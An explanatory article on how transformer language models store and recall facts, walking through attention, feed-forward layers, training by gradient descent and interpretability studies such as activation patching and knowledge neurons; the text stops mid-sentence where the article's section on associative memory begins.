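# How transformer language models store and use knowledge, and how it compares with human knowledge

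## How a transformer works and how training sets its weights

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Everything it has learned is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that then stay the same for every text. Given the words "Angela Merkel speaks", a well-trained model assigns a high probability to "German", which it computes by multiplying and adding vectors. Nobody enters facts into the weights, and they contain no table of people's native languages.

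Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. The leading translation systems were then recurrent networks, which processed a sentence one word at a time and used a single memory state to carry forward what they had gathered. The transformer instead compared every position in the text directly with every other, using a mechanism called attention. Millière (2025) points out in *Transformers*, an encyclopedia entry for cognitive scientists, that the name is misleading because cognitive science did not directly inspire the mechanism. The 2017 model had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. Most large language models since then have kept only the decoder.

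### From text to vectors

A fixed procedure first splits a prompt, such as "Angela Merkel speaks", into tokens. This procedure differs between models. *PatchLens* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, uses four tokens for "Colosseum". For simplicity, this section treats each word in "Angela Merkel speaks" as one token.

The model then looks up each token's row in a learned matrix. This row is the token's embedding, a vector of 512 numbers in the 2017 model and of up to tens of thousands in large models. The embedding of "Merkel" is the same in every sentence and doesn't encode word order, so the model needs a separate source of position information. Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector to each embedding, built from sine and cosine waves of different lengths. Many current models, including the one that the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes,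 instead use rotary position embeddings. These rotate certain vectors inside the attention layers by an angle that grows with the token's position, so that a comparison of two tokens depends on how far apart they are.

From this point on, each position carries a running vector through the network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made the now standard name for it popular: the residual stream. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part, and both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. *Weight Patching* (2026) writes the attention step in the form that most models now share, and the feed-forward step has the same shape:

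x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(Norm(x′))

Norm is a rescaling that keeps the numbers in a workable range. The arithmetic in the examples that follow leaves it out.

Because every step is an addition, the final vector equals the embedding plus everything the layers have added. Researchers say a component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the vector by its weights, and "writes" when it adds a vector back. Elhage and colleagues note that a contribution stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. They studied very small models without feed-forward layers, but the additive structure is part of the architecture, so it holds at any size.

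This description needs one amendment for some of the newest models. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the residual stream consists of several parallel vectors per position, and a matrix mixes them between layers. The matrix's entries are non-negative and each row and column sums to one, which prevents the mixing from amplifying the signal. Earlier contributions still reach later layers, but as a weighted blend.

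### Attention

Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. It does so through attention heads, of which each layer has several working in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The query of one position and the key of another give a score for how relevant the second is to the first. The value is what the head will copy if the score is high. For all positions at once, Vaswani and colleagues write:

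Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The dot products are divided by √dₖ because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and large scores can make softmax's gradients, which training depends on, tiny.

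We can compute one head by hand, using two-dimensional vectors for the three tokens. The head acts at the last position, "speaks", from which the model will predict the next word. In this example, W_K leaves a vector unchanged, W_V swaps its two numbers, and W_Q swaps and doubles them. The vector for "speaks" is (1, 0), so its query is (0, 2).

| Token | Vector | Key | Value | Query · key | Divided by √2 | Attention weight |
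|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angela | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.187 |
| Merkel | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.768 |
| speaks | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.045 |

The head's result is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its attention weight:

0.187 × (1, 0) + 0.768 × (2, 1) + 0.045 × (0, 1) = (1.72, 0.81)

A fourth learned matrix, W_O, converts this result into the format of the residual stream. If W_O leaves the result unchanged here, adding it to the vector at "speaks" changes that vector from (1, 0) to (2.72, 0.81). Most of what the head added came from "Merkel", so the last position now carries information about the name one word earlier.

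Elhage and colleagues point out that the calculation splits into two separate parts. W_Q and W_K alone determine which positions contribute, and W_V and W_O determine what the head copies from them. The attention weights are therefore a poor guide on their own to what a head does. A weight of 0.768 is the share of Merkel's value that goes into the sum, but it does not show how large that value is or what it contains. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers now generally regard raw attention weights as unfaithful explanations of a model's behaviour.

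In a language model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. "Angela" can attend only to itself, and "Merkel" cannot attend to "speaks". A mask enforces this by setting the forbidden scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so the table of attention weights has zeros above the diagonal, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes. Because no position has access to the word that follows it, the model can be trained to predict the next word at every position of a text in a single pass.

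Comparing every position with every earlier one takes a lot of computation in long texts. DeepSeek-V4, which accepts up to a million tokens, merges the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into compressed entries. A head in such a model sometimes copies from an entry that combines several tokens rather than from a single token, which makes it harder to describe how a fact moves from one word to another.

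### Feed-forward layers and their neurons

The feed-forward part, also called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately. In the 2017 version it multiplies the vector by one matrix, replaces negative results with zero and multiplies by a second matrix. With the constant terms left out, which many recent models omit anyway, the formula is:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁) W₂

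The numbers between the two matrices are the activations of the layer's neurons. There are typically about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Ferrando and colleagues rewrite the formula neuron by neuron, which makes it easier to see what each one does:

FFN(x) = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … , where n is a neuron's activation and w is its output vector

Each neuron has an input vector (a column of W₁) and an output vector (a row of W₂). The dot product of the residual stream with the input vector determines the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its output vector by the activation and adds the result to the stream. Suppose the stream holds the vector (2.72, 0.81) from the earlier example, and a neuron has input vector (1, −1) and output vector (0, 2). The dot product is 2.72 − 0.81 = 1.91. This is positive, so the activation is also 1.91. The neuron adds 1.91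 × (0, 2) = (0, 3.82), and the vector becomes (2.72, 4.63). If the second number had been larger than the first, the activation would have been zero and the neuron would have added nothing. Some researchers interpret feed-forward layers as memories because each neuron pairs an input pattern with a stored output.

Most open models now use a gated version. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several of these, and the one called SwiGLU became the standard. A gated neuron has two input vectors. It computes a dot product with each, passes the first through a smooth curve named Swish, and multiplies the two results:

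activation = Swish(x · w_gate) × (x · w_in), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The layer needs three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the comparison fair. After 524,288 training steps, the log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on text held out from training was 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.677 for the original layer. The gain is modest but required no extra parameters or computation. Shazeer had no explanation for it and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), which lists Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU, still calls the theoretical reasons poorly understood.

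In the original design an activation is never negative, so a neuron can only add its output vector. A gated neuron can also subtract it, so the same neuron can push a prediction in opposite directions in different contexts. If the gate vector is still (1, −1) and w_in is (−1, 0), the gate's dot product is again 1.91, which Swish turns into 1.66. The dot product with w_in is −2.72, so the activation is about −4.5 and the neuron subtracts 4.5 times its output vector from the stream.

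Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared what gated neurons read with what they write in 12 models by measuring the angles between their weight vectors. In the early and middle layers, many neurons write roughly the same direction that their w_in vector picks out, which strengthens a property already present. Towards the final layers, the mix shifts towards neurons that write the opposite direction, which weakens the property. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the strengthening neurons help with the recall of facts, but measurements of the weights alone cannot show whether they do.

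Many large models also divide the feed-forward layer into separate blocks of neurons called "experts", only a few of which process any given token. In Solar Open, a small router network selects 8 of 128 experts for each token, and one further expert is always active. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion weights but uses 49 billion, about 3 per cent, for any one token. In its first few layers, the choice of experts depends only on the token's identity, so "Merkel" goes to the same experts in every sentence. In later layers, the choice depends on the context. To locate a fact in such a model, researchers first have to find out which experts process the relevant token.

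We can't fully check how well this description fits the best-known commercial systems. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026), for example, lists the architecture of GPT-5 as undisclosed. The open models, however, closely resemble one another. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) calls its combination of rescaling, rotary positions, SwiGLU and additive updates "Llama-style", after Meta's models.

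### From the last vector to a prediction

After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by an output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the vector is that token's score, or logit. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities.

Suppose the vocabulary had three tokens, "English", "German" and "French", with scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives roughly 7, 2 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The most probable token, "English", is wrong for Merkel, as might happen early in a model's training. To produce text, a program draws a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the calculation again.

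The scores are linear in the last vector, and that vector is a sum, so researchers can split a score into the parts that each head and neuron contributed directly (with the final rescaling held fixed). Ferrando and colleagues describe this as a basic tool for tracing a prediction to its sources. The embedding also contributes directly to the score, without passing through any layer. Elhage and colleagues observe that this direct path can only express which word tends to follow which. For example, it helps explain "Obama" after "Barack", but it could not produce "German" after "speaks", because the relevant name is at another position and only attention can fetch it.

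### How training sets the weights

The weights start out as random numbers. Training takes existing text, has the model predict each next token, and changes the weights so that the token which really came next would have received a higher probability. The quantity that training reduces is the next-token loss:

loss = −log(probability of the correct token)

The loss is zero when the model assigns the correct next token a probability of 1, and 1.61 when it assigns a probability of 0.2. The gradient measures how much the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. Each step of gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

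The output matrix gives the simplest example of such a step. Suppose the training text reads "Angela Merkel speaks German", the probabilities are those just computed, and the last vector is (1, 2). With softmax and this loss, the derivative with respect to each token's score is the error, meaning the token's probability minus its target. The target is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. The gradient for a token's row is its error times the last vector, and with a step size of 0.1 the row changes by −0.1 times the gradient.

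| Token | Probability | Target | Error | Change to the token's row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | (−0.07, −0.14) |
| German | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 | (+0.08, +0.16) |
| French | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | (−0.01, −0.02) |

If the same vector (1, 2) comes up again, the score for "German" is higher by 0.08 × 1 + 0.16 × 2 = 0.4, and the score for "English" is lower by 0.35. The probability of "German" rises from 0.20 to about 0.34, and the loss falls from 1.61 to 1.09.

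The three changes together form a matrix in which every entry is one number from the error times one number from the input, multiplied by −0.1. Mathematicians call such a matrix the outer product of the two vectors:

change in W = −(step size) × error × inputᵀ

The update associates an input pattern, here the vector (1, 2), with an output, here more "German" and less "English". It stores this association by changing the same weights that the model uses for every other input. The effect on another input depends on how much that input resembles (1, 2). For the vector (2, −1), which is at right angles to (1, 2), the score for "German" changes by 0.16 − 0.16 = 0. For (1, 1), it rises by 0.24. This overlap between inputs allows the model to generalise, but it also causes interference. If (1, 1) were the vector after "Emmanuel Macron speaks", the update on Merkel would make the model slightly worse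 on Macron, and later steps would have to correct the error.

Backpropagation finds the gradients for the many matrices before the output matrix by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output. The error at the last vector is a sum of the output rows, each multiplied by its token's error: 0.7 times the row for "English", minus 0.8 times the row for "German", plus 0.1 times the row for "French". Moving the vector in the opposite direction to this sum would bring it closer to the "German" row. Backpropagation uses this error to compute how the weights in the layer below should change and what error to pass to the next layer down, then repeats this for each layer.

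As before, the gradient for each weight matrix is the outer product of the matrix's input and the error at its output, summed over the positions in the text. For the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, the input is the neuron activations. At each position, a neuron with zero activation therefore contributes no change to its output vector, while the most active neurons contribute the largest changes to theirs. In attention layers, the error passes back through the attention weights, so a mistake made at "speaks" also changes weights that were applied to "Merkel". Researchers dispute whether brains could learn by any comparable procedure.

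Ferrando and colleagues mention a technique, the backward lens, that translates the gradient matrices of feed-forward layers into vocabulary tokens so that researchers can study how new information enters the weights. Unlike the example, an actual training step adds up outer products from a great many texts, and an optimizer reshapes the total before applying it, so nobody can later read one sentence's contribution cleanly from the weights. Vaswani and colleagues used the optimizer Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients, and DeepSeek-V4 relies on a newer one, Muon.

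DeepSeek trained the larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens. It then trained separate versions for fields such as mathematics and coding, first on selected examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Finally, it trained one model to imitate all of these versions. Training on selected examples normally uses the same next-token loss on different texts. Reinforcement learning and the final imitation have other targets, but they also use gradients to change the weights.

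### Weights, activations and two kinds of knowledge

Once training ends, the weights are fixed. The model uses them to compute a new set of numbers, called activations, for each text. Activations include the vectors in the residual stream, the queries and keys, the values of the neurons, and the attention weights, which despite their name are not among the fixed weights.

A transformer uses two kinds of knowledge. Parametric knowledge is stored in the weights, such as a tendency to continue "Angela Merkel speaks" with "German". Contextual knowledge comes from the prompt. If the prompt begins "In this novel all politicians speak only Danish", the model can answer "Danish" because attention heads copy the information from the earlier words. The weights don't change, so the model goes back to "German" when a new prompt leaves out that sentence.

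The two can conflict, and a correct answer alone does not show which of them produced it. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) studied such conflicts by tracing the residual stream while models processed factual and counterfactual statements, and then changing a few entries in the attention weights. Contextual knowledge also always depends on the trained weights. The heads that copy "Danish" can do so only because training gave them suitable matrices, and later layers can interpret the word only through weights that training set.

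### Probes, ablation and activation patching

Most claims about what happens inside a model rest on one of three tests. The main distinction, which *PatchLens* draws, is between methods that only observe activations, which show what a model represents, and methods that change an activation, which show what the model uses.

The first kind includes probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. To find out whether a model represents nationality, researchers might record its activations for the names of several hundred German and French politicians, train a probe on most of them and test it on the rest. If a linear probe classifies the remaining names correctly, some direction in the space of activations separates the two groups.

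An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Ferrando and colleagues stress that such a probe establishes a correlation between activations and labels, and that the model's predictions may depend on something else. The probe may also have learned the task from its own training examples. Researchers commonly check for this by training a second probe on shuffled labels. If that probe also does well, it is just good at memorising. An inaccurate probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the information may be present in a form too complicated for the probe to detect.

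In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution and measure how the output changes. They set the component's activation to zero, replace it with its average over many texts, or substitute its value from an unrelated text. If the probability of "German" then falls sharply, the component may have mattered for this prompt, but the model may also have failed because later layers never encountered a zero there in training. Ablation can also make an important component appear dispensable, because later components sometimes compensate for its loss.

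*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes activation patching in three runs of the model. In the first, the model processes "Angela Merkel speaks" and researchers save its activations. In the second, it processes "Emmanuel Macron speaks" and should favour "French". The third run repeats the Macron prompt, but researchers replace one activation with its saved value from the Merkel run. If the output shifts from "French" to "German", that activation carried information that affects which language the model predicts. Researchers can also patch a Macron activation into the Merkel run to test whether the model still answers "German". The two directions can give different results. If two heads each carry the nationality, patching either one into the Macron run may be enough to produce "German", while replacing only one in the Merkel run changes little.

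Patching gives stronger evidence than a probe because it establishes a cause, at least for the prompts tested. But it locates a point that the information passes through, which may not be where the fact is stored. For example, swapping the vector at the name's position before the first layer will change the answer every time, but this only replaces one name with another. The weights that hold the fact could be anywhere in the layers above. *Weight Patching* tries to narrow this gap by analysing both weights and activations at the level of individual heads and neurons.

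Where in its weights does a model store a fact such as Merkel's mother tongue, and in what form? How does this kind of knowledge compare with the concepts and memories of a person who knows the same fact?

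## How a model recalls a fact, step by step

To continue "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German", a model has to combine the person's name with "mother tongue". Researchers call the person the subject, "mother tongue" the relation and "German" the attribute. According to an account developed in 2023, the model works in three steps. Attention heads in the first layers gather the tokens of the name at its last token, "Merkel". Feed-forward layers at that position then add attributes of the person to the residual stream, perhaps "German", "Berlin" and "chancellor". In later layers, attention brings the relation to the last position of the prompt, "is", and extracts the matching attribute from the "Merkel" position.

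Most of the original experiments used models that are now old and small. Later work has complicated the third step in particular.

### Gathering the name

The first step is necessary for many names because neither half alone identifies the person. "Jordan" could be a basketball player, a country or a first name. *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts by a Google DeepMind team, traces how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, recalls which sport an athlete plays. The team used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 per cent.

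The researchers replaced the output of every attention head from the third layer onwards with its average. A linear classifier could still read the sport from the last token of the name almost as accurately as before, so the first two layers do nearly all of the gathering. For two-token names, they could even replace those two layers with the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname, with a modest loss of accuracy. After the first two layers, the vector identifies the athlete, but a linear classifier can't yet read the sport from it reliably.

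### Adding attributes

The sport becomes readable over the next few layers. By layer 6, the classifier was about 90 per cent accurate, compared with roughly 33 per cent for guessing among three sports. It was only slightly less accurate when the Google DeepMind team gave the model a name without a question. The model evidently retrieves the sport whenever it processes the name, even when the prompt doesn't ask about sport.

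In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues tested a much wider range of facts. They used about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 (the version with 1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion), and included only facts that the model got right. At each layer, they multiplied the vector at the subject's last token by the output matrix, as if it were the final vector, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They counted how many of these also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share approached 50 per cent in the upper layers, compared with 4.1 per cent for the average of the subject's embeddings in GPT-2.

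To find the source of these attributes, the researchers set the output of ten consecutive layers to zero at the subject's last token. Removing early feed-forward outputs cut the share by about 88 per cent, compared with less than 30 per cent for attention outputs. However, the measure captures association more than truth. GPT-J's list for the quarterback Joe Montana included "football" and "NFL", but GPT-2's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Bangkok" and "Thailand" as well as "Jakarta".

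Newer models also finish processing the name in early layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each. They copied the name's vectors from one layer into all later layers, which stops further processing of the name, and found the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

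The vector at that layer is necessary but often not enough. When Hochman and colleagues kept it for the later layers but used a different subject's vectors in the earlier layers, Llama failed on 44.5 per cent of prompts and Qwen on 56 per cent. So other positions must also use unfinished versions of the name from earlier layers. Many facts also have backup routes through other layers.

Which component does what may also depend on the model's architecture. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward layers are important in GPT-type models, but finds that the associations are concentrated more in attention in Qwen-type models. The evidence for the second step is therefore stronger on what happens at the name than on which component does it.

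### Extracting the answer

Attention has to carry information about Merkel to "is", the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to selected earlier ones, over 9 neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position first, early enough to influence which information about the subject is added there.

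They next checked whether the final answer already ranked first among all tokens in the attention output at the last position. In GPT-2, it did so in at least one layer for 68.2 per cent of the prompts, compared with 31.3 per cent for feed-forward outputs. When they read the subject's vector directly at the same layers, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. The heads were therefore picking the answer out of many candidates, not just passing along the most prominent one.

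In the athlete study, one head in layer 16 was mostly responsible for this step. The Google DeepMind team multiplied that head's value and output matrices by the output rows for the three sports, which gave a linear classifier without further training. When this classifier replaced the model from layer 16 onwards, accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 per cent. But the prompts always asked about sport, so the experiment couldn't show how a model chooses between a sport and, say, a birthplace.

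### Contributions that add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that selection to be less precise than the three-step account suggests. They mainly studied Pythia 2.8B, using 106 prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", that covered ten relations. For each head, they calculated how much of its effect on each token's score came from the subject and how much from the relation.

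Some attention heads, called subject heads, read almost entirely from the subject and extract the same attributes whatever the question is. For example, a subject head that extracts sports still raises the score of "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads read almost entirely from the relation and raise the scores of many answers of the right type, such as a whole list of countries, without raising the correct one more than the others. Mixed heads do both, and the feed-forward layers at the last position mostly raise the scores of answers of the right type.

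The correct answer scores highest because it is the only one supported by both sides. The scores below are invented to show this for Merkel.

| Candidate | Added from "Merkel" | Added from "mother tongue" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Berlin | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| chancellor | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| French | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| English | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The contributions from "Merkel" alone give "German", "Berlin" and "chancellor" a probability of 0.31 each. With both columns, softmax gives "German" a probability of 0.65, although no single component determines Merkel's mother tongue.

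After excluding a few components that lowered the correct answer's score, Chughtai and colleagues found that, across the prompts, subject heads supplied 18 per cent of that score, relation heads 24 per cent, mixed heads 27 per cent and feed-forward layers 30 per cent. How much each contributes varies a lot between relations. Removing the relation heads' direct contribution increased the loss by 710 per cent for questions about a landmark's country, but by only 11 per cent for questions about a food's main nutrient.

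These results conflict with part of the third step. If the last position uses the relation to query the subject, heads should attend to "Merkel" more when the prompt asks for something they can extract. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads that did this, all for attributes related to countries. Their data set is small and contains only facts with short, categorical answers, so query-like extraction may matter more for other facts. In a larger Pythia model, some relation heads did favour the correct answer, because earlier heads had already copied facts about the subject to the relation's tokens.

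### When the relation comes first

All of those prompts name the subject before the relation. In "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the name's tokens can't attend to "mother tongue", so the model must add attributes to "Merkel" with no information about the question. The Merkel prompt used here has the opposite order, so "Merkel" can attend to "mother tongue", and the layers at that position could in principle favour languages from the start. But the words "mother tongue" can no longer pick up facts about Merkel, so the extra route in the larger Pythia model isn't available.

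The order of the subject and relation in the prompt seems to matter little. Geva and colleagues found that information about the subject reached the last position in the same range of layers either way. Blocking the relation did more damage, and over more layers, when it came first, but they attribute this to GPT-like models' heavy dependence on the first token of a text. Hochman and colleagues also found no strong effect of order, but only a few of their prompts put the subject first, and they leave the question open.

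### A fact given in the prompt

When a model recalls a stored fact, the name acts as a trigger and the weights supply the content, as Beckmann (2026) puts it in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*. If the prompt itself contains an answer, the model can copy it instead. For example, given the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is Danish. The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the model can copy "Danish" from the first sentence. The best-understood mechanism for this copying is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in small models with two attention layers.

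1. In an early layer, a head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies information about the token there. The vector at "Danish" now records that the previous token was "is".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final "is" produces a query that matches the keys of positions preceded by "is". "Danish" therefore receives a high attention weight.
3. The head copies the value from "Danish" to the last position, which raises the score for "Danish" as the next token.

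This requires two layers because the key in the second step depends on what the first head wrote. It needs no stored fact about Merkel and works just as well with invented names. Chughtai and colleagues left out prompts such as "The Sydney Opera House is in the city of Sydney" because they expected induction heads to produce the answer.

Many prompts require a model to combine information in the prompt with facts stored in its weights. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?". The answer isn't in the prompt, so the model can't copy it. The model has to infer from the examples that the relation is nationality and recall Curie's nationality from its weights.

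Huang and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with a feed-forward layer that already stored all the facts, and trained only its attention. They prove that the attention head learns to give equal weight to the two tokens within an example but different weights to different examples, unlike an induction head. In their experiments, eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy. But training required the model to output the relation before the answer, and they show that without this step its accuracy could not exceed one third.

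### When prompt and weights disagree

In the Danish example, the stored fact and the copied one compete because both routes add to the scores at the last position. The model picks the answer with the higher total, whether or not it is true. If the stored route gives "German" a score of 4, an induction head has to add more than 4 to "Danish" to override it.

*Competition of Mechanisms*, the 2024 study of factual and counterfactual prompts, found that the heads that most helped the stored fact attended to the counterfactual word in the prompt and lowered its score. They did little to raise the score of the stored answer. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found that some of the most influential heads promote both the prompt and memory, although researchers at first tended to sort heads into one group or the other. Switching off a "memory head" can therefore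 also weaken the model's use of the prompt.

### When no fact is stored

Softmax assigns a probability to every token, so a model will complete "The mother tongue of X is" even if X is an invented person. However, Hochman and colleagues cite evidence that a probe on the vector at the last token of a name can estimate how much the model knows about the subject before it generates any text.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the source of this signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to reconstruct activations from a few directions in a large set. Some directions became active on names of athletes, films, cities and songs that the model could answer questions about, and others on names that it could not. Strengthening an "unknown" direction made the chat version of the model decline to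 answer questions about famous people, and strengthening a "known" direction made it invent answers about people who don't exist. The unknown direction also made later attention heads attend less to the name, which would interrupt the extraction step.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, a group of features that lead to "I can't answer" is active by default, and features for familiar names suppress it. The name Michael Jordan activates the suppressing features, so the model answers "basketball", but the invented name Michael Batkin doesn't, so the model responds that it has no record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the suppressing features for Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess. They worked with a simplified replacement for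 parts of the network, but interventions like this one on the original model support their interpretation.

The same circuit can fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, although the model couldn't recall any of his actual papers. The additive account helps explain why such errors sound plausible. Relation heads promote answers of the right type for any subject, so a model with no stored fact about a person's mother tongue will still name a language.

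## The view that facts are key-value pairs in the feed-forward weights

When the early feed-forward layers add "German" to the residual stream at "Merkel", the information has to come from the weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. The simplest explanation is that these layers work like a dictionary, in which one set of weights responds to the name and another stores the information to add. These layers are also an obvious place to look for stored facts because they contain about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights.

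### Neurons as keys and values

The dictionary reading only renames the parts of the layer. If we call each neuron's input vector its key, k, and its output vector its value, v, the formula for the original feed-forward layer becomes:

FFN(x) = max(0, x · k₁) v₁ + max(0, x · k₂) v₂ + …

The dot product measures how well the residual stream x matches a key, and the layer adds that key's value to the stream in proportion to the match. A neuron that stored Merkel's mother tongue would have a key close to the vector at "Merkel" and a value that raises the score of "German".

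Attention has nearly the same form, since it also compares a vector with keys and adds up the matching values. But attention computes its keys and values from each text, whereas those of a feed-forward layer are fixed weights. The feed-forward layer also has no softmax, so one strong match doesn't reduce the others. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), Vaswani and colleagues pointed out the resemblance in 2017. The key-value reading fits gated layers a little less well, because each value's contribution depends on two matches and is sometimes subtracted.

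### What the keys and values contain

We can't tell from the formula alone whether the keys and values mean anything. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues looked at what activates individual neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked 160 of its 65,536 neurons at random, ten per layer. For each neuron, they found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that activated it most, and asked graduate students in language processing to describe any pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25.

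They found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6 per key. Between 65 and 80 per cent of the sentence beginnings fitted at least one pattern. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly about wording. One key in the first layer, for example, matched text ending in "substitutes". Keys in the upper layers more often matched a topic or meaning, such as television programmes or the start of a time range ("from 7:00 pm Friday until").

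To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the output matrix, as if it were the model's final vector. They then checked whether the highest-scoring token matched the next word in the text that most activated the corresponding key. While this almost never happened in the first ten layers, agreement reached 3.5 per cent in the upper layers, which is low but far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance.

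These results support the idea that neurons detect patterns, but very few of the patterns are facts with a subject, a relation and an attribute. The students also saw only the texts that activated a neuron most, so the results don't show what it does at lower activations. A layer's prediction also usually depends on many neurons together. A typical text activated 10 to 50 per cent of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value in it.

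### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, went looking for the neurons behind particular facts. They used BERT, an older transformer that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they raised a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up how sensitive the probability of "Dublin" was to the neuron at each step. If n is the normal activation and P the probability of the correct answer as a function of the activation, the score is:

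score = n × ∫₀¹ P′(αn) dα

A neuron with a high score might only reflect the wording of the prompt. Dai and colleagues therefore used about nine differently worded prompts per fact and kept only the neurons that scored highly for most of them. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864 in the model. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these "knowledge neurons" on average, and two facts with different relations shared almost none.

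Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. The researchers also tried to change facts by subtracting the embedding of the old answer from the neurons' values and adding eight times the embedding of a new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4 per cent of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons.

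There is solid evidence that a few neurons in this model can affect a particular fact. The average of four is less meaningful, because Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold until the average lay between two and five. Without these neurons, the correct answer kept about 71 per cent of its probability, so much of the support for it came from elsewhere.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" measured neurons only at the blank, where BERT produces its answer, and found most knowledge neurons in the top layers. In the recall studies of GPT-type models, attributes appear at the subject's name and in much earlier layers. Some knowledge neurons may therefore help express an answer that other parts of the network have already retrieved. Later researchers turned to causal tracing, a form of activation patching, and to edits of whole weight matrices.

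### Many facts in one matrix

A stronger version of the view drops the idea that each fact has its own neurons. It treats a weight matrix as an associative memory, which stores many pairs of vectors on top of one another. The matrix is the sum of the outer products of the values and their keys:

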